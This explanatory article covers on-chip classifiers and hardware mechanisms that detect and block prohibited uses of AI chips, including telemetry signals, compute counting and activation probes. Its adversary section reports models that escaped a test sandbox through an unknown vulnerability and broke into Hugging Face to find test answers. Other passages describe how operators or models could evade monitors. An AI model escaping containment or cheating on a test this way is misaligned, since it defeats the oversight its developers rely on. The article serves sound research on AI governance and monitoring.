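# On-chip neural classifiers for detecting and blocking prohibited uses of AI chips

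## What the device would do and where the idea comes from

An on-chip neural classifier for AI regulation is a small neural network that would run in a protected part of an AI chip. It would use signs of what the chip is doing to infer whether the chip's work breaks a rule, then allow the work, slow it or stop it. The rule could come from a licence, an export control or a treaty. Nobody appears to have built the complete device, but engineers have built or simulated most of its parts, usually for other purposes, and a few researchers have sketched how the parts might fit together.

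An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor for the matrix arithmetic behind AI models, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU) in a data centre. Its workload is the job it is running at a given moment. Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that hold what the model has learned, by repeatedly running data through the model. Inference uses a finished model to answer requests without changing the weights. Other workloads include climate simulation and cryptocurrency mining.

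A running chip produces telemetry, which consists of readings of its own power draw, temperature, memory use and data traffic. Data centres rely on these readings to prevent overheating and spot failures early. Telemetry also supplies the data on which a security policy or firmware (the low-level software that runs the hardware) acts. It never shuts anything down on its own, as Sharma points out in *'Kill switch'*, a November 2026 newspaper column.

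A secure enclave is an isolated part of a chip whose code and data the machine's owner cannot read or change through ordinary software. Engineers call it a trusted execution environment (TEE) if it can also prove to outsiders which code the hardware loaded. The proof, called an attestation, is a statement that the chip signs with a key its manufacturer built in. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, notes that related mechanisms already keep unauthorised apps off iPhones, let Google check remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres, and deter cheating in online games.

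### One case in five steps

If the operator of a data centre licensed only for inference started to train a new model on some of its chips, the device would have to measure, infer, decide, act and report.

Measuring is the easy part, as long as nobody interferes with the readings. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used nine readings that Nvidia's GPUs already provide, including power draw, memory use and traffic to and from the rest of the server, and took them once a second. The readings contain none of the model's weights or training data.

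Next the classifier has to determine which workload produced those readings. Training leaves a physical trace because it involves more arithmetic than inference. A model doing inference runs each piece of text forward through its layers. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how every weight should change and takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. Training therefore uses about three times as much energy as inference for the same amount of text. Rahman and Tajdari argue that the operator can spread that energy over a longer period or do less training, but cannot skip the backward pass and still train the model. Their classifier takes a stretch of readings, thirty seconds long in their main results, and calculates the probability that the chip is training. It is a random forest, a vote among 400 decision trees, but a neural network would do the same job in the same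 place.

To judge whether a use is prohibited, the device needs the classifier's probability score, a rule saying which uses are allowed, and a threshold for how high the score must be before it flags a breach. A score of 0.9 for training would be unremarkable in a data centre with a training licence, but a likely breach in one without a licence. Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator hunting for covert training to want high sensitivity and tolerate false alarms, while a cloud company with paying customers would demand stronger evidence before flagging anyone.

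Once the score crosses the threshold, the chip can refuse the job, slow it or stop it. Slowing is useful when the classifier might be wrong, because it holds back a suspect job so that someone can investigate, and a legitimate customer suffers a delay instead of a shutdown.

The last step is a report to the verifier, meaning the regulator, treaty body or auditor whom the operator has to convince. The chip signs the report with its built-in key, and the report could contain only a verdict, a time, and an attestation of which classifier produced the verdict.

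This is a favourable case, because the forbidden computation differs from the permitted one. Many prohibited uses involve the same computation as permitted ones. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, give the example of chips used to search a computer system for vulnerabilities. Nothing on the chip shows whether the person behind the search wants to repair the vulnerabilities or exploit them.

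Instead of using a classifier, manufacturers could enforce an inference-only rule by making chips that are of little practical use for training. In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers proposed a ten-year pause in which manufacturers would make only such chips. Wesley Holliday, a Berkeley philosopher in the group, explained in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that the chips would restrict certain operations that training needs. This would remove the need to guess whether a workload is training, but the restriction would be built into the hardware, so a data centre full of these chips presumably could not switch to training if its licence later allowed it.

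### From licence check to classifier

The CNAS report of January 2024 proposed a way to block chips from running, but did not include a classifier. Every high-performance data-centre AI chip would have a hardened security module, which would let the chip run only if it had valid, up-to-date firmware and, where the rules required one, a current operating licence. The licence would be a key that the manufacturer or a regulator renews periodically. The proposal was aimed mainly at export controls, and the module would check the licence regardless of what the chip was computing. CNAS added that trustworthy firmware could also enforce limits on how people use the chips, and later proposals developed that idea.

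The August 2024 memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* proposed a second processor beside the accelerator to determine whether a computation complied with the rules. Its inputs could include the instructions on their way to the accelerator, performance counters and traces of the running program. Bypassing the check should leave the chip permanently inoperable, and the rule-makers should be able to change the rules without retooling the hardware. A classifier would fit easily into such a processor, but the memo's own example is to analyse the planned computation in advance and count its operations. The memo's proposers hoped to have compelling prototypes by the end of 2025.

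*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024), an interim report from the same month, proposed the scheme as a basis for international governance. Researchers in hardware security, machine learning and policy also met at a workshop that August. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), which reported on the workshop, distinguished mechanisms that let outsiders see how developers use their chips from mechanisms that enforce rules on them. It left resistance to tampering, privacy and cost as open problems for both.

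By April 2025 the flexHEG group had made enforcement optional. Its new series of reports, commissioned by the British research funder ARIA, kept the extra processor but called it the guarantee processor. According to the second part, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), this processor would collect data from the accelerator and run the checks inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. A chip's owner might use it only to prove claims to others, such as that a model took less than a certain amount of computation to train. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, quotes the group as conceding that its original vision, fully automatic compliance checking on the device, is "unlikely to be feasible", in part because states would regard it as a violation of their sovereignty. A classifier that blocks work by itself is closer to that original vision than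 to the 2025 design.

Two papers from the summer of 2026 supplied much of what was missing. In June, Rahman and Tajdari published their classifier and listed what the surrounding hardware would have to provide. The monitor needs a way to read the counters without the operator being able to falsify the readings, and a signed channel to the verifier with a safeguard against anyone resending old readings from permitted workloads. The chip must also verify the monitoring software at startup, so that nobody can swap in a classifier that labels every workload as inference. Rahman and Tajdari also suggest pairing detection with hardware that limits the performance of chosen applications. In principle, their proposal covers all five steps, and it is probably the closest anyone has come to describing the whole device.

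In their July paper *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, the Princeton engineers Ma and Forzani (2026) simulated ways of slowing a GPU by restricting its memory system, and left the question of when to do so to others. They name two possible triggers. A trusted authority could send a cryptographically signed command, which an adversary might try to intercept or block. Or the chip could classify model behaviour itself, which would keep the entire process in hardware with no external interface. They want the chip to detect a misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developers did not intend, which is more ambitious than distinguishing training from inference. They write that this relies on advances in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. Rahman and Tajdari's results therefore provide little evidence about whether Ma and Forzani's trigger would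 work.

### Who would try to get round it

How much protection the device needs depends on the adversary, and the proposals have three different ones in mind.

A cloud tenant rents time on someone else's GPUs and disguises training as another workload. Rahman and Tajdari define the tenant as controlling its own programs but not the operating system, the hardware, or the hypervisor (the software that divides one machine among several customers). The cloud company can do the monitoring if it is willing. The case for putting the classifier on the chip is weakest here, because the tenant already cannot tamper with an ordinary program on the host machine.

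An operator who owns the hardware, as in the inference-only data centre, controls all the software and can feed a monitor false readings unless something in the hardware prevents it. Such an operator can also physically open the hardware. Ansari groups these adversaries by their resources, from commercial firms that mostly look for software weaknesses, through well-funded non-state groups, to states with semiconductor laboratories. He thinks even a state would struggle to modify thousands of chips one at a time, so he would accept hardware on which an attack leaves evidence that inspectors can find later.

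The remaining adversary is an AI model acting on its own. Ma and Forzani imagine a model with broad access to the machine it runs on, able to execute code and rewrite the low-level programs that drive the GPU. Part of this scenario has a recent precedent. Digital Trends' *OpenAI is working on a 'kill switch'* recounts that in July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on cybersecurity tasks in a supposedly isolated environment. The models found a previously unknown vulnerability, used it to reach the internet, and broke into the infrastructure of the AI company Hugging Face to look for answers to their test. The chips' owner and the verifier are normally on the same side against such an adversary, and they need a control beneath any software that the model can reach. Ma and Forzani assume that neither a model nor a human attacker can alter the hardware on the chip. This seems reasonable for a model,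 but when the attacker is a government that owns the chips, it comes close to assuming that the device is secure.

### How mature the parts are

Ansari reviewed the literature on 20 hardware-level mechanisms for AI governance and in April 2026 rated each on a four-point scale. "Currently deployable" mechanisms have working prototypes or production systems. "Near-term" mechanisms need engineering but no fundamental research. Mechanisms rated "requires R&D" are technically plausible but have no working prototype, and "speculative" ones are concepts with no clear way to build them. Where the sources disagreed, Ansari took the more cautious view. The table matches his ratings to the steps of the device.

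| Step | Nearest mechanism in the taxonomy | Rating in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | On-chip metering of computation | Requires R&D |
| Infer | Workload classification | Currently deployable in cooperative settings; near-term against evasion |
| Decide, in protected hardware | TEE attestation of workloads; flexHEG | Requires R&D |
| Act | Off-switches in hardware; remote disablement | Requires R&D; remote disablement is also politically speculative |
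| Report | Remote attestation | Near-term on commercial TEEs; requires R&D against determined adversaries |

Measurement has a low rating even though Nvidia's H100, a data-centre GPU, already counts operations, memory accesses and data traffic. Nvidia designed those counters for debugging, and they are accessible through the firmware, so Ansari considers them the weakest basis for governance when the operator is hostile. The device needs everything listed in the table, so its overall rating can be no better than "requires R&D". CNAS estimated that the development work would take leading chip firms 18 months to 4 years, and Ansari cites a further 4 years before enough of the new chips would be in use.

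Detection has advanced more than enforcement since April, when Ansari wrote that nobody had systematically tested workload classifiers against deliberate evasion. Two months later, Rahman and Tajdari tested them against 20 families of disguise on nine GPU models. In September, *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) extended the work to side channels, the physical traces that a working machine gives off. On the enforcement side, Ma and Forzani's throttles exist only in a simulator. Sharma, writing in November, knew of no widely documented case in which a chipmaker had acknowledged remotely disabling customers' chips over an export-control violation.

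The nearest thing to a finished product is Nvidia's Sentry, which IT Brew's *Why an AI 'kill switch' is complicated* dates to 28 September 2026. Sentry monitors AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little human supervision. It runs on a separate processor, the BlueField-4, and Nvidia claims in Gulf News' *Nvidia builds hardware 'kill switch' to stop AI agents that go rogue* that it can quarantine an agent within milliseconds of the agent crossing a boundary. Sentry would then be measuring, deciding and acting in isolated hardware, which is a good part of the chain. But the boundaries are preset rules on access to things such as files, networks and credentials, so Sentry does not have to work out what kind of workload a chip is running. And its customers are companies that want to restrain their own agents, so it would not stop an operator from hiding a training run from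 a regulator.

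## What a chip can observe and which rules can be inferred from it

Unlike Sentry, a classifier has to work out what the chip is computing. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* lists five kinds of evidence it could use: power, performance counters, traffic between chips, the instructions a chip receives and the contents of its memory. A device on the chip could in principle use all five. Sensors outside the chip are less precise because they have to infer its behaviour from external measurements, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a survey of ways to check compliance with AI treaties. Using several signals makes deception harder, because an operator has to falsify all of them consistently.

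### Five signals

Power is the hardest signal to fake, since falsifying the measurement generally takes a physical modification. The readings built into Nvidia's GPUs also seem to be accurate. Rahman and Tajdari put a smart plug between a desktop computer and the wall, and on ordinary workloads the plug's reading rose by 0.97 watts for each extra watt the GPU reported. Several of the disguised workloads kept the computer's main processor unusually busy, which added 100 watts or more that the plug registered but the GPU's readings missed.

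What power draw reveals about a workload depends on how often the sensor takes a reading. Ansari, writing mainly about meters for whole facilities, judged that power alone could not distinguish AI training from other heavy computing such as climate simulation. Five months later, *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* described an experiment with a current probe clamped around a single GPU's power cables and sampled ten million times a second. Current alone was enough to separate training, inference and non-AI work in most cases. Keeping only one sample in 256 barely changed the results, so a production sensor could be much slower.

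Readings taken once a second reveal little about a model or its users, but faster readings can reveal a lot. Attackers have used physical side channels to recover the design and weights of neural networks. They have also reconstructed users' text from mixture-of-experts models, because these models route each piece of text through a few specialised subnetworks chosen according to the text. The raw output of a fast sensor would therefore have to stay inside the enclave.

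Performance counters record how often events occur on the chip, such as arithmetic operations and memory accesses. Dividing arithmetic operations by bytes moved to and from memory gives a workload's arithmetic intensity, which is high for training but also for some inference. Rahman and Tajdari ran 286 non-training configurations on an H100, and 101 of them fell within training's range. Processing a prompt with a language model matched training almost exactly, but generating the reply did not, because it spends most of its time fetching data from memory. The overlap between training and inference rules out a simple threshold on arithmetic intensity. It does not mean that a third of ordinary inference resembles training, because Rahman and Tajdari picked these configurations as difficult cases.

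Counters expose no text or weights, but *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) warns that whoever controls the host computer can reset, forge or suppress them. Even accurate counters can mislead. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that an operator could hide the difference in chip utilisation between training and inference by accepting roughly 20% higher costs.

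Traffic between chips is more informative for large jobs. A big training run links thousands of chips, which have to exchange gradients, the corrections to the model's weights. Inference runs efficiently on groups of dozens to a few hundred closely connected chips, and the groups need to exchange little beyond text. Rahman and Tajdari say training on several GPUs is easier to detect than training on one because of the pattern of gradient exchange. Their nine readings do not include traffic over NVLink, the direct connection between GPUs in a server, so the classifier must have detected the pattern indirectly.

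Monitoring traffic from outside requires either unencrypted traffic or the key. The flexHEG design avoids this requirement with an interlock, a guarantee processor on the path that data takes into and out of the accelerator. The interlock would encrypt the data itself and could inspect it first. It would also have access to any confidential material the chips exchange. An operator could not easily route data around the interlock, but better methods of training over slow connections could make the traffic pattern less distinctive.

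A GPU receives its instructions as kernels, small programs that each perform a step such as multiplying two matrices. A verifier could identify the backward pass fairly directly from a log of kernels, along with much of the model's architecture. But training and inference both rely on matrix multiplication, which Monfared and colleagues note accounts for over 90% of a language model's arithmetic. This is why the catalogue of verification methods rates the feasibility of blocking backpropagation, the procedure that the backward pass carries out, as low and suggests that it may be impossible. A log is also weak evidence if the chip does not execute the instructions faithfully. The guarantee processor could check that it does by recomputing a random portion of the results.

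Memory holds the most evidence of what a chip is doing, but also the most confidential information. During inference it contains the model's weights and the key-value cache, a store of intermediate results for the text so far. Training adds gradients and the optimizer's state, which the training algorithm uses to decide how far to move each weight, and it changes the weights themselves. A device could periodically compute a hash of the weights, a short fingerprint that reveals nothing about their contents, and check whether it had changed. A change might mean training, or only that the operator had loaded another model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers this kind of monitoring possible within three years but leaves open how to build it and how reliable it would be. Finding the weights is difficult if the operator has obscured where or how the chip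 stores them.

### Why training leaves a trace

Training a neural network takes three times as much computation as the forward pass alone because of the arithmetic in each layer. In simplified form, a layer multiplies its input *x* by a matrix of weights *W* to produce an output *Wx*. The forward pass does this once per layer. The backward pass starts from the error in the model's final output and does two multiplications of the same size at each layer. One multiplies the error by the transpose of *W* to pass it back to the preceding layer. The other multiplies the error by *x* to calculate how each weight should change.

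A forward pass takes about two operations per weight for each token (a word or part of a word), one multiplication and one addition. Inference on a model with *N* weights therefore takes about 2*N* operations per token. Training also requires a backward pass, which takes about 4*N*, for a total of about 6*N*. With 70 billion weights, inference takes about 140 billion operations per token and training about 420 billion.

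This ratio is of limited use to a verifier because it compares the energy for the same amount of text, and none of Rahman and Tajdari's nine readings measures how much text the chip has processed. A GPU that is reading long prompts can be about as busy as one that is training. Training then uses more energy per token because it processes fewer tokens per second, which the device cannot observe, and not because it draws more power. Rahman and Tajdari's own classifier separates training from inference by how the readings vary over time and ignores the absolute levels of power and memory use.

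Training has a distinctive rhythm. After the forward and backward passes, the chip changes the weights in a step called the optimizer update. This step involves little arithmetic but a lot of reading and writing, so memory speed limits it and power drops briefly. In the side-channel experiment, this dip was the most useful feature for recognising training. On large clusters, chips that start and stop together can cause large power swings, which reached tens of megawatts when Meta trained Llama 3.1, its largest model at the time.

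Fine-tuning can make the update much harder to spot. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common and inexpensive method, trains only a small set of added weights, which shortens the dip. Some training also runs several forward and backward passes before each update, so updates are less frequent. The side-channel experiment was set up so that every five-second recording of training contained at least one complete update. A monitor of a real data centre could not rely on this and would have to record for longer.

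### From signals to rules

The evidence that a device needs depends on what the rule prohibits.

| Rule | Evidence needed | Chips to observe | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | Power or counters over time, perhaps changes in memory | One | Some training consists mostly or entirely of forward passes |
| No training run above a compute limit | Operation counts, traffic and a record of outside data | Every chip that contributed | Earlier computation can enter as outside data |
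| No more than a set number of chips on one job | Traffic | The whole group | Training over slow connections |
| Approved models only | Hashes of the weights | One | Finding the weights in memory |
| No help with cyberattacks or weapons | Text or the model's internal activations | Each chip that serves the model | The same text can have a lawful purpose |

A rule against all training is the easiest to check on a single chip, because each chip that performs a backward pass produces its own evidence of training. Lawmakers have preferred compute thresholds. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and a US order, revoked in January 2025, required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations. Both relied on developers' own figures, as Ansari notes. Data from a single chip cannot show whether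 a run has crossed such a threshold, because the chip may have done a tiny fraction of the work, and an operator could present one large run as several unrelated small ones.

Rules about harmful assistance need a different kind of evidence, because a model performs the same sequence of matrix multiplications whether it explains how to make a nerve agent or how to make bread. Power and utilisation, read once a second, may reflect the length of the answer but not its meaning. The device would need the text or the activations, which are the intermediate numbers through which the model represents what it is processing. Both are in the chip's memory, so the device would have to find and interpret them there or get them from the software that runs the model. It could do this inside the enclave and release only a verdict, but it would lose the privacy advantage of a monitor that never touches content.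 Even the text would often leave the user's purpose unclear, as with the search for vulnerabilities.

### Counting operations across chips

The flexHEG design would enforce a compute limit by counting every operation that could have influenced a result, on whichever chip it ran. Each interlock keeps a log with a separate count for each chip. At the start of a job, the chips switch off and on again to clear their memory, and each interlock gives itself a new identifier and sets its count to zero. Whenever a chip sends data to another, its interlock attaches the whole log. The receiving interlock keeps the higher of the two logs' counts for each chip.

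With three chips, A, B and C, and unrealistically small numbers, the logs would develop like this:

| Event | A's log | B's log | C's log |
|---|---|---|---|
| A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to B | A: 2,000 | A: 2,000 | empty |
| B performs 1,000 and sends its result to A and C | A: 2,000; B: 1,000 | A: 2,000; B: 1,000 | A: 2,000; B: 1,000 |
| C performs 500 | A: 2,000; B: 1,000 | A: 2,000; B: 1,000 | A: 2,000; B: 1,000; C: 500 |
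| A performs 400 more and sends the result to C | A: 2,400; B: 1,000 | A: 2,000; B: 1,000 | A: 2,400; B: 1,000; C: 500 |

C's entries now add up to 3,900, which is the work the chips have done. If each chip kept only one running total and added every total it received, C's total would be 8,900, because A's early work would reach it by several routes. B's log still shows 2,000 for A, which is correct because A's last 400 operations have not affected anything B holds.

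The log stays manageable even for an enormous cluster, at about 30 megabytes for a million sources. A chip that sends results while still calculating could understate its count, so the interlock adds an allowance in advance and halts the transmission if the chip exceeds it. A signed certificate with the full log can accompany any result that leaves the cluster, which lets a later job take the earlier work into account.

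Without that certificate, an operator could pass off the results of one run as fresh outside data for a second and restart the operation count from zero. The flexHEG proposal would require an auditor to confirm where large amounts of data came from, or else impose a delay. If each run had to stop at 10^26 operations and its results could not enter another run for three months, reaching 10^27 would take at least 30 months by the proposal's estimate. A delay of a few seconds might be enough to stop an operator from secretly splitting a run across clusters working in parallel.

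All this assumes that each interlock has a reliable count of its own chip's operations, which might come from performance counters, the kernels or an estimate based on power use. The rule would also have to define which operations count. Chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so a developer could honestly describe a run as 10^25 operations when the hardware performed 1.5 × 10^25.

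### When training looks like inference

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a set of tasks, a checking program or another model scores the attempts, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to favour what worked. Developers use it heavily to teach models to reason at length. The attempts, called rollouts, are ordinary text generation and use only forward passes. They run on the same inference software that serves customers, and memory speed limits them in the same way, according to *SortedRL* (2026).

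Rollouts also take up most of the time. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, collected others' measurements, which ranged from about 70% to over 90% of each training step. They measured 49% themselves, rising to 58% when the model produced longer chains of reasoning. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) describes a Cantonese model whose main reinforcement learning stage took 1,697 GPU-hours, compared with 327 for the other kinds of training combined. Generation made up 81% to 87% of a typical step in that stage, so roughly 70% of the GPU time spent training this model went to generation, which looks like inference.

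Because of this, a classifier that judges short stretches of readings can miss training. In an extreme case, the experiment in *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026), a typical step lasted about 413 seconds, of which the weight update took about 10. Only about one in ten randomly chosen thirty-second windows would include any part of the update. A device that monitored the chip continuously would still have a chance to catch an update about every seven minutes, if it gave one clear sign of training more weight than a long run of windows without one.

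That works if the same chip generates the rollouts and updates the weights. If the operator uses separate chips, those that generate never perform a backward pass. They might still be identifiable because they receive new weights after each update and, in many systems, sit idle until the slowest attempt finishes. When one chip does both jobs, its memory holds gradients and optimizer state alongside the key-value cache (*NgramRL*, 2026), so memory could reveal training even when power draw suggests inference. Nobody seems to have tested a classifier on any of these signals. Neither Rahman and Tajdari's 867 training runs nor the side-channel recordings included reinforcement learning. The nearest equivalents were disguised runs that mixed training with inference.

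Some training has no backward pass. Evolution strategies make many slightly altered copies of a model, run each one forward, score the results, and move the weights towards the alterations that scored well. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) used this approach to fine-tune all the weights of language models with billions of parameters. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) ran it at up to 91% of the speed of pure inference, with results on reasoning tasks that were competitive with a standard form of reinforcement learning. The chips had to exchange only scores, not gradients, so the usual pattern of traffic between chips would disappear too.

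Rahman and Tajdari's argument that the backward pass is unavoidable therefore holds for standard methods but not for all training. How much this matters depends on whether evolution strategies can train a frontier model from scratch, which remains unproven. Sarkar and colleagues did use them to train a language model from scratch, but needed populations of up to about a million altered copies of the model. Evolution strategies look more threatening to a ban on fine-tuning than to a ban on training frontier models.

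Sometimes the same computation is both training and inference. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, trains its Composer model on the model's work for real users, and Cursor's *Real-time RL for Composer* describes a process that produces a new version every five hours. When Composer answers a request, the chip is both serving a customer and generating training data. The chip's power use, instructions and memory at that moment can't show whether the work counts as training, inference or both, because that depends on how the output is used later.

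A compute limit handles this better than a ban on training. The flexHEG count treats forward and backward passes alike, so it includes rollouts if their results reach the chips that update the weights. It would also include evolution strategies, because even a single score would carry a log of the computation that produced it. However, scores are so small that an exemption for minor amounts of outside data could leave them out unless it were written carefully. The count misses attempts that a chip discards without sending anything on, which could be a substantial omission if a developer generates many failed solutions for every one it keeps.

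## The inputs, size and running cost of the classifier

The classifier's size and running cost depend mostly on its inputs. A classifier that only has to recognise training can run on a microcontroller, the kind of cheap processor found in a washing machine. Judging what a model's text means takes either much more hardware or access to the model's activations.

### From readings to a score

Rahman and Tajdari polled their nine signals once a second without measurably slowing the GPU, but more detailed measurements can slow the work greatly. Rahman and Tajdari cite WAVE, a system that recognises types of inference with a profiler, a tool for debugging individual kernels. The profiler makes the monitored work take 13 to 54 times as long.

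The software then cuts the stream of readings into overlapping thirty-second windows. A new window starts every fifteen seconds, so most readings are used in two decisions. Five-second windows were almost as accurate, but short windows are the most likely to miss the infrequent weight updates of reinforcement learning.

The software summarises the readings in each window as 166 numbers, called features. Of these, 117 are simple statistics, 13 for each signal, such as the average, the spread and the highest value. Another 15 measure how closely a signal resembles its own readings from a few seconds earlier, which detects the repeating pattern of training. The rest include the ratio of power to utilisation, the time memory use takes to level off, and the share of the window in which the chip was idle.

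Two random forests then work in sequence. The first uses all the features to classify the workload as AI or non-AI. The second separates training from inference without using the absolute levels of power and memory. It therefore cannot rely on levels typical of particular models and GPUs, and an operator gains nothing by matching the levels of a permitted job.

The resulting score is calibrated, meaning about nine in ten windows that score 0.9 for training are training. Calibration depends on how common training was in the data, and 867 of Rahman and Tajdari's 1,404 runs were training. In a data centre where almost nobody trains, a score of 0.9 would overstate the probability unless someone adjusted it.

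### A network of twenty kilobytes

A neural network could take the readings directly, without hand-made features. Nine signals read once a second for thirty seconds give 270 inputs, which the software would first rescale so that watts and degrees have similar ranges. In a simple design, a layer of 64 units receives all 270 inputs. Each unit multiplies each input by a separate weight, adds the products and a constant called a bias, and replaces a negative result with zero. A layer of 32 units does the same with those 64 results. Three final units each produce one number, the first for training, the second for inference and the third for other work.

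| Layer | Weights | Biases | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 270 inputs to 64 units | 17,280 | 64 | 17,344 |
| 64 units to 32 | 2,048 | 32 | 2,080 |
| 32 units to 3 | 96 | 3 | 99 |
| Total | 19,424 | 99 | 19,523 |

At 8 bits per parameter, the network takes up about 20 kilobytes, roughly as much as ten pages of plain text.

The software turns the three final numbers into probabilities by raising *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each and dividing each result by the sum of all three. If the numbers were 2.1 for training, 0.4 for inference and −1.0 for other work, the results would be about 8.17, 1.49 and 0.37, and the probabilities would be 81%, 15% and 4%. These would need calibrating against real data, because neural networks often assign too high a probability to their top answer.

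One decision takes about 19,400 multiplications, one for each weight. A microcontroller running at 100 megahertz and spending ten clock cycles on each multiplication would finish in about two milliseconds. With a decision due every fifteen seconds, it would be idle more than 99.9% of the time. These layer sizes are illustrative, but a network ten times larger would still need only about 200 kilobytes of memory and 20 milliseconds per decision.

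Suitable processors may already be on the chip. According to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Nvidia reportedly puts 10 to 40 small cores, based on the open-source RISC-V design, on each GPU to handle jobs such as chip management and security. Running a classifier on one of these cores would require enough spare memory and Nvidia's help with the firmware. The report also roughly estimates the extra cost AI developers could bear for the whole flexHEG system: 1–2% in typical cases, 5% if regulation requires it, and 20% with high-level political support. A 20-kilobyte network would use a negligible part of any of these budgets.

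### Trees or a neural network

In both of the main workload studies of 2026, the final classifier was a random forest. Rahman and Tajdari compared four methods, none of them a neural network. The random forest reached 98.2% accuracy, and XGBoost, another way of combining decision trees, reached 98.1%. A support vector machine, which can draw curved boundaries between classes, reached 96.2%. Logistic regression, which only adds up weighted features, reached 89.8%. Its lower accuracy suggests that combinations of features matter. For example, steady power draw might mean one thing when memory use is rising and another when it is flat. Neural networks can also learn such combinations, so one would probably have come close to the random forest's accuracy, but these results give no reason to think it would have done better.

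The small amount of data is another reason to prefer trees. The 1,404 runs produced about 26,000 windows, but windows from the same run are so similar that they provide much less evidence than 26,000 independent examples would. A network with 19,523 parameters could memorise much of the data. Hand-made features supply knowledge about training that a network would otherwise have to learn from examples. They also let the designer choose what to leave out, whereas a network given raw readings would receive the absolute levels again unless the software removed them, for example by subtracting each window's average.

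A forest can need more memory than a network, though. Rahman and Tajdari used 400 trees with no limit on depth. If each tree had 500 branching points and endpoints in total, at eight bytes each, the forest would need 1.6 megabytes, about 80 times as much memory as the network. It would still be fast, because a decision follows only one path through each tree, for a total of perhaps 6,000 comparisons. An engineer short of memory could prune the trees or choose a network. Ease of inspection is a weak reason to prefer the forest, since a person can read one small decision tree but not 400 deep ones.

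The case for using a neural network is stronger when the input is a raw, fast signal. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, each five-second recording of a GPU's current contained 50 million samples, which the software condensed into 30 features, mostly describing frequencies. Keeping only one sample in 256 would still leave about 195,000. A 64-unit layer connected to all of them would need 12.5 million weights, too many for a small microcontroller.

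A convolutional network avoids this by sliding the same few weights along the whole recording. With sixteen filters of 64 weights each, moved sixteen samples at a time, that layer would need only 1,024 weights. It would still perform about 12.5 million multiplications, which would take the microcontroller described above a little over a second. The network might find patterns that nobody had thought to turn into a feature, but it would probably need far more than the experiment's 1,610 recordings to learn them reliably.

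Learned classifiers have few good alternatives for text and activations, because nobody can specify by hand which of a model's thousands of internal numbers indicate that it is explaining how to make a nerve agent.

### Classifiers that judge content

A text classifier is a language model trained to classify other models' conversations. With a billion parameters at 8 bits each, it would fill a gigabyte, about 50,000 times as much as the telemetry network. It would also need about a billion multiplications per token, which would take the microcontroller 100 seconds, or nearly 14 hours for a 500-token answer. Small secure processors typically have kilobytes or a few megabytes of their own memory, so the weights would have to be stored in the accelerator's memory or on an additional chip, and the device would have to protect them there.

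Text classifiers are practical on a data centre's ordinary hardware, but they require a lot of extra computation. An earlier Anthropic system that screened conversations for help with weapons of mass destruction increased computation by 23%, more than the highest figure in the flexHEG guide. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reduces the extra computation with a linear probe, which reads activations that the model has already computed. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability that the conversation is harmful.

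For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations in each, the probe needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion parameters needs about 8 billion, over 20,000 times as many. A single token can produce a misleadingly high score, so the system keeps a moving average of the scores, which requires storing only one number between tokens.

In Anthropic's system, the probe screens all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a text classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model. The system then combines the two scores. This took about a fortieth as much compute as running a text classifier on every conversation, and 3.5% as much as Anthropic's previous generation of classifiers. If the previous generation did add 23% overhead, the new system would add a little under 1%.

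*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes built to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes made about as few errors as language-model classifiers at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Passing the 8% of prompts with uncertain probe results to a language model seemed to reduce errors further, although the margins of error were wide. Google has put probes of this kind into its Gemini models.

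A linear probe that averaged its score over the whole prompt missed 99% of attacks in very long prompts, because the few harmful tokens barely changed an average taken over hundreds of thousands of harmless ones. Google's preferred probe, which scores stretches of ten tokens and keeps the highest score, missed 3%. Neither this probe nor the language models came close to stopping deliberate attempts to evade them.

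A probe's weights would fit in a small enclave. The 46-layer example needs about 190 kilobytes. But the chip would have to send the probe 188,416 activations for every token, and the microcontroller could process only about 50 tokens a second, whereas a GPU serving many users can generate thousands. Reading only one layer, as Google's probes do, would raise this to roughly 2,400 tokens a second, but Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe became less accurate as they used fewer layers. The accelerator could easily run the probe and send only the score to the enclave, but a verifier would then need assurance that it had run the right probe on the right activations.

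The bigger obstacle for a regulator is that each probe works on only one model. Anthropic and Google can train a probe whenever they release a model, because they have its activations and labelled examples of misuse. A device in someone else's data centre might have to monitor any model the operator loads, and a different model would represent the same ideas with different numbers. Probes would therefore work best under a rule that allows only approved models. The device could store a probe for each and select the right one by checking a hash of the model's weights.

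### Malware detectors as a precedent

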